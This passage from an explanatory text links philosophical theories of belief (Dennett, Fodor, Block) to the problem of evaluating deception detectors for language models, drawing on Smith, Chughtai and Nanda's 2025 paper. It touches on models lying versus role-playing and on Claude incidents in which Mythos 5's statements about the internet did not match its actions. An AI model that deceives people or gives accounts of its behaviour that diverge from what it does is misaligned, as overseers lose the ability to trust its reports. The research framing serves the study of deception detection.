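In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett held that an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them picks out a real pattern in its behaviour, one that lets us predict the behaviour far more efficiently than a list of the agent's movements would. Two such patterns can be equally real. Suppose "it wants tea" correctly predicts 90 of an agent's 100 choices, and "it wants the hottest drink" also predicts 90, but they go wrong on different choices. Later choices may favour one of them. If both keep predicting equally well, Dennett thought, no deeper fact determines which is the agent's real desire, even though the two sometimes predict different choices.

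Realists reply that beliefs and desires are states inside the agent that cause its behaviour. Jerry Fodor argued that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in reasoning and action. If so, there is a fact about what the tea drinker wants even if its choices never reveal it. To argue that internal workings matter, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block denied that it would be intelligent.

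Realism gives researchers a good reason to look inside networks, and the edited-record experiments on Claude make more sense if there is something definite to find. But realism doesn't guarantee a single answer. As we saw with flexible maps, a network's activations can fit more than one account of what they represent. Realists also still have to say which role in the network makes a state a belief or a desire.

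### Why language models are especially hard to interpret

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a view close to Dennett's, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. They don't think this test always gives a unique answer. For example, if you say that you left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

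To test a deception detector, researchers need clear examples of a model trying to deceive somebody. To identify them, we have to know what the model believes and wants. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. With an animal, we can usually assume that it wants something like food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit its behaviour.

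A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with its instructions. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. But when they gave it implausible scenarios, such as playing a secret agent who hides a security breach from the president, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again once they told it to stop role-playing. A model's false statement might therefore be a lie, role-play or a sincere mistake, and the words alone may not show which.

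We can catch a person lying when their actions contradict their words, but a chatbot mostly produces text. If it makes contradictory statements, there may be no action to show which one reflects its beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use tools and carry out tasks, because these models' actions provide separate evidence. In the Claude incidents, Mythos 5's actions stayed the same when its statements about the internet changed, which gave researchers a reason to doubt that those statements explained what it did.
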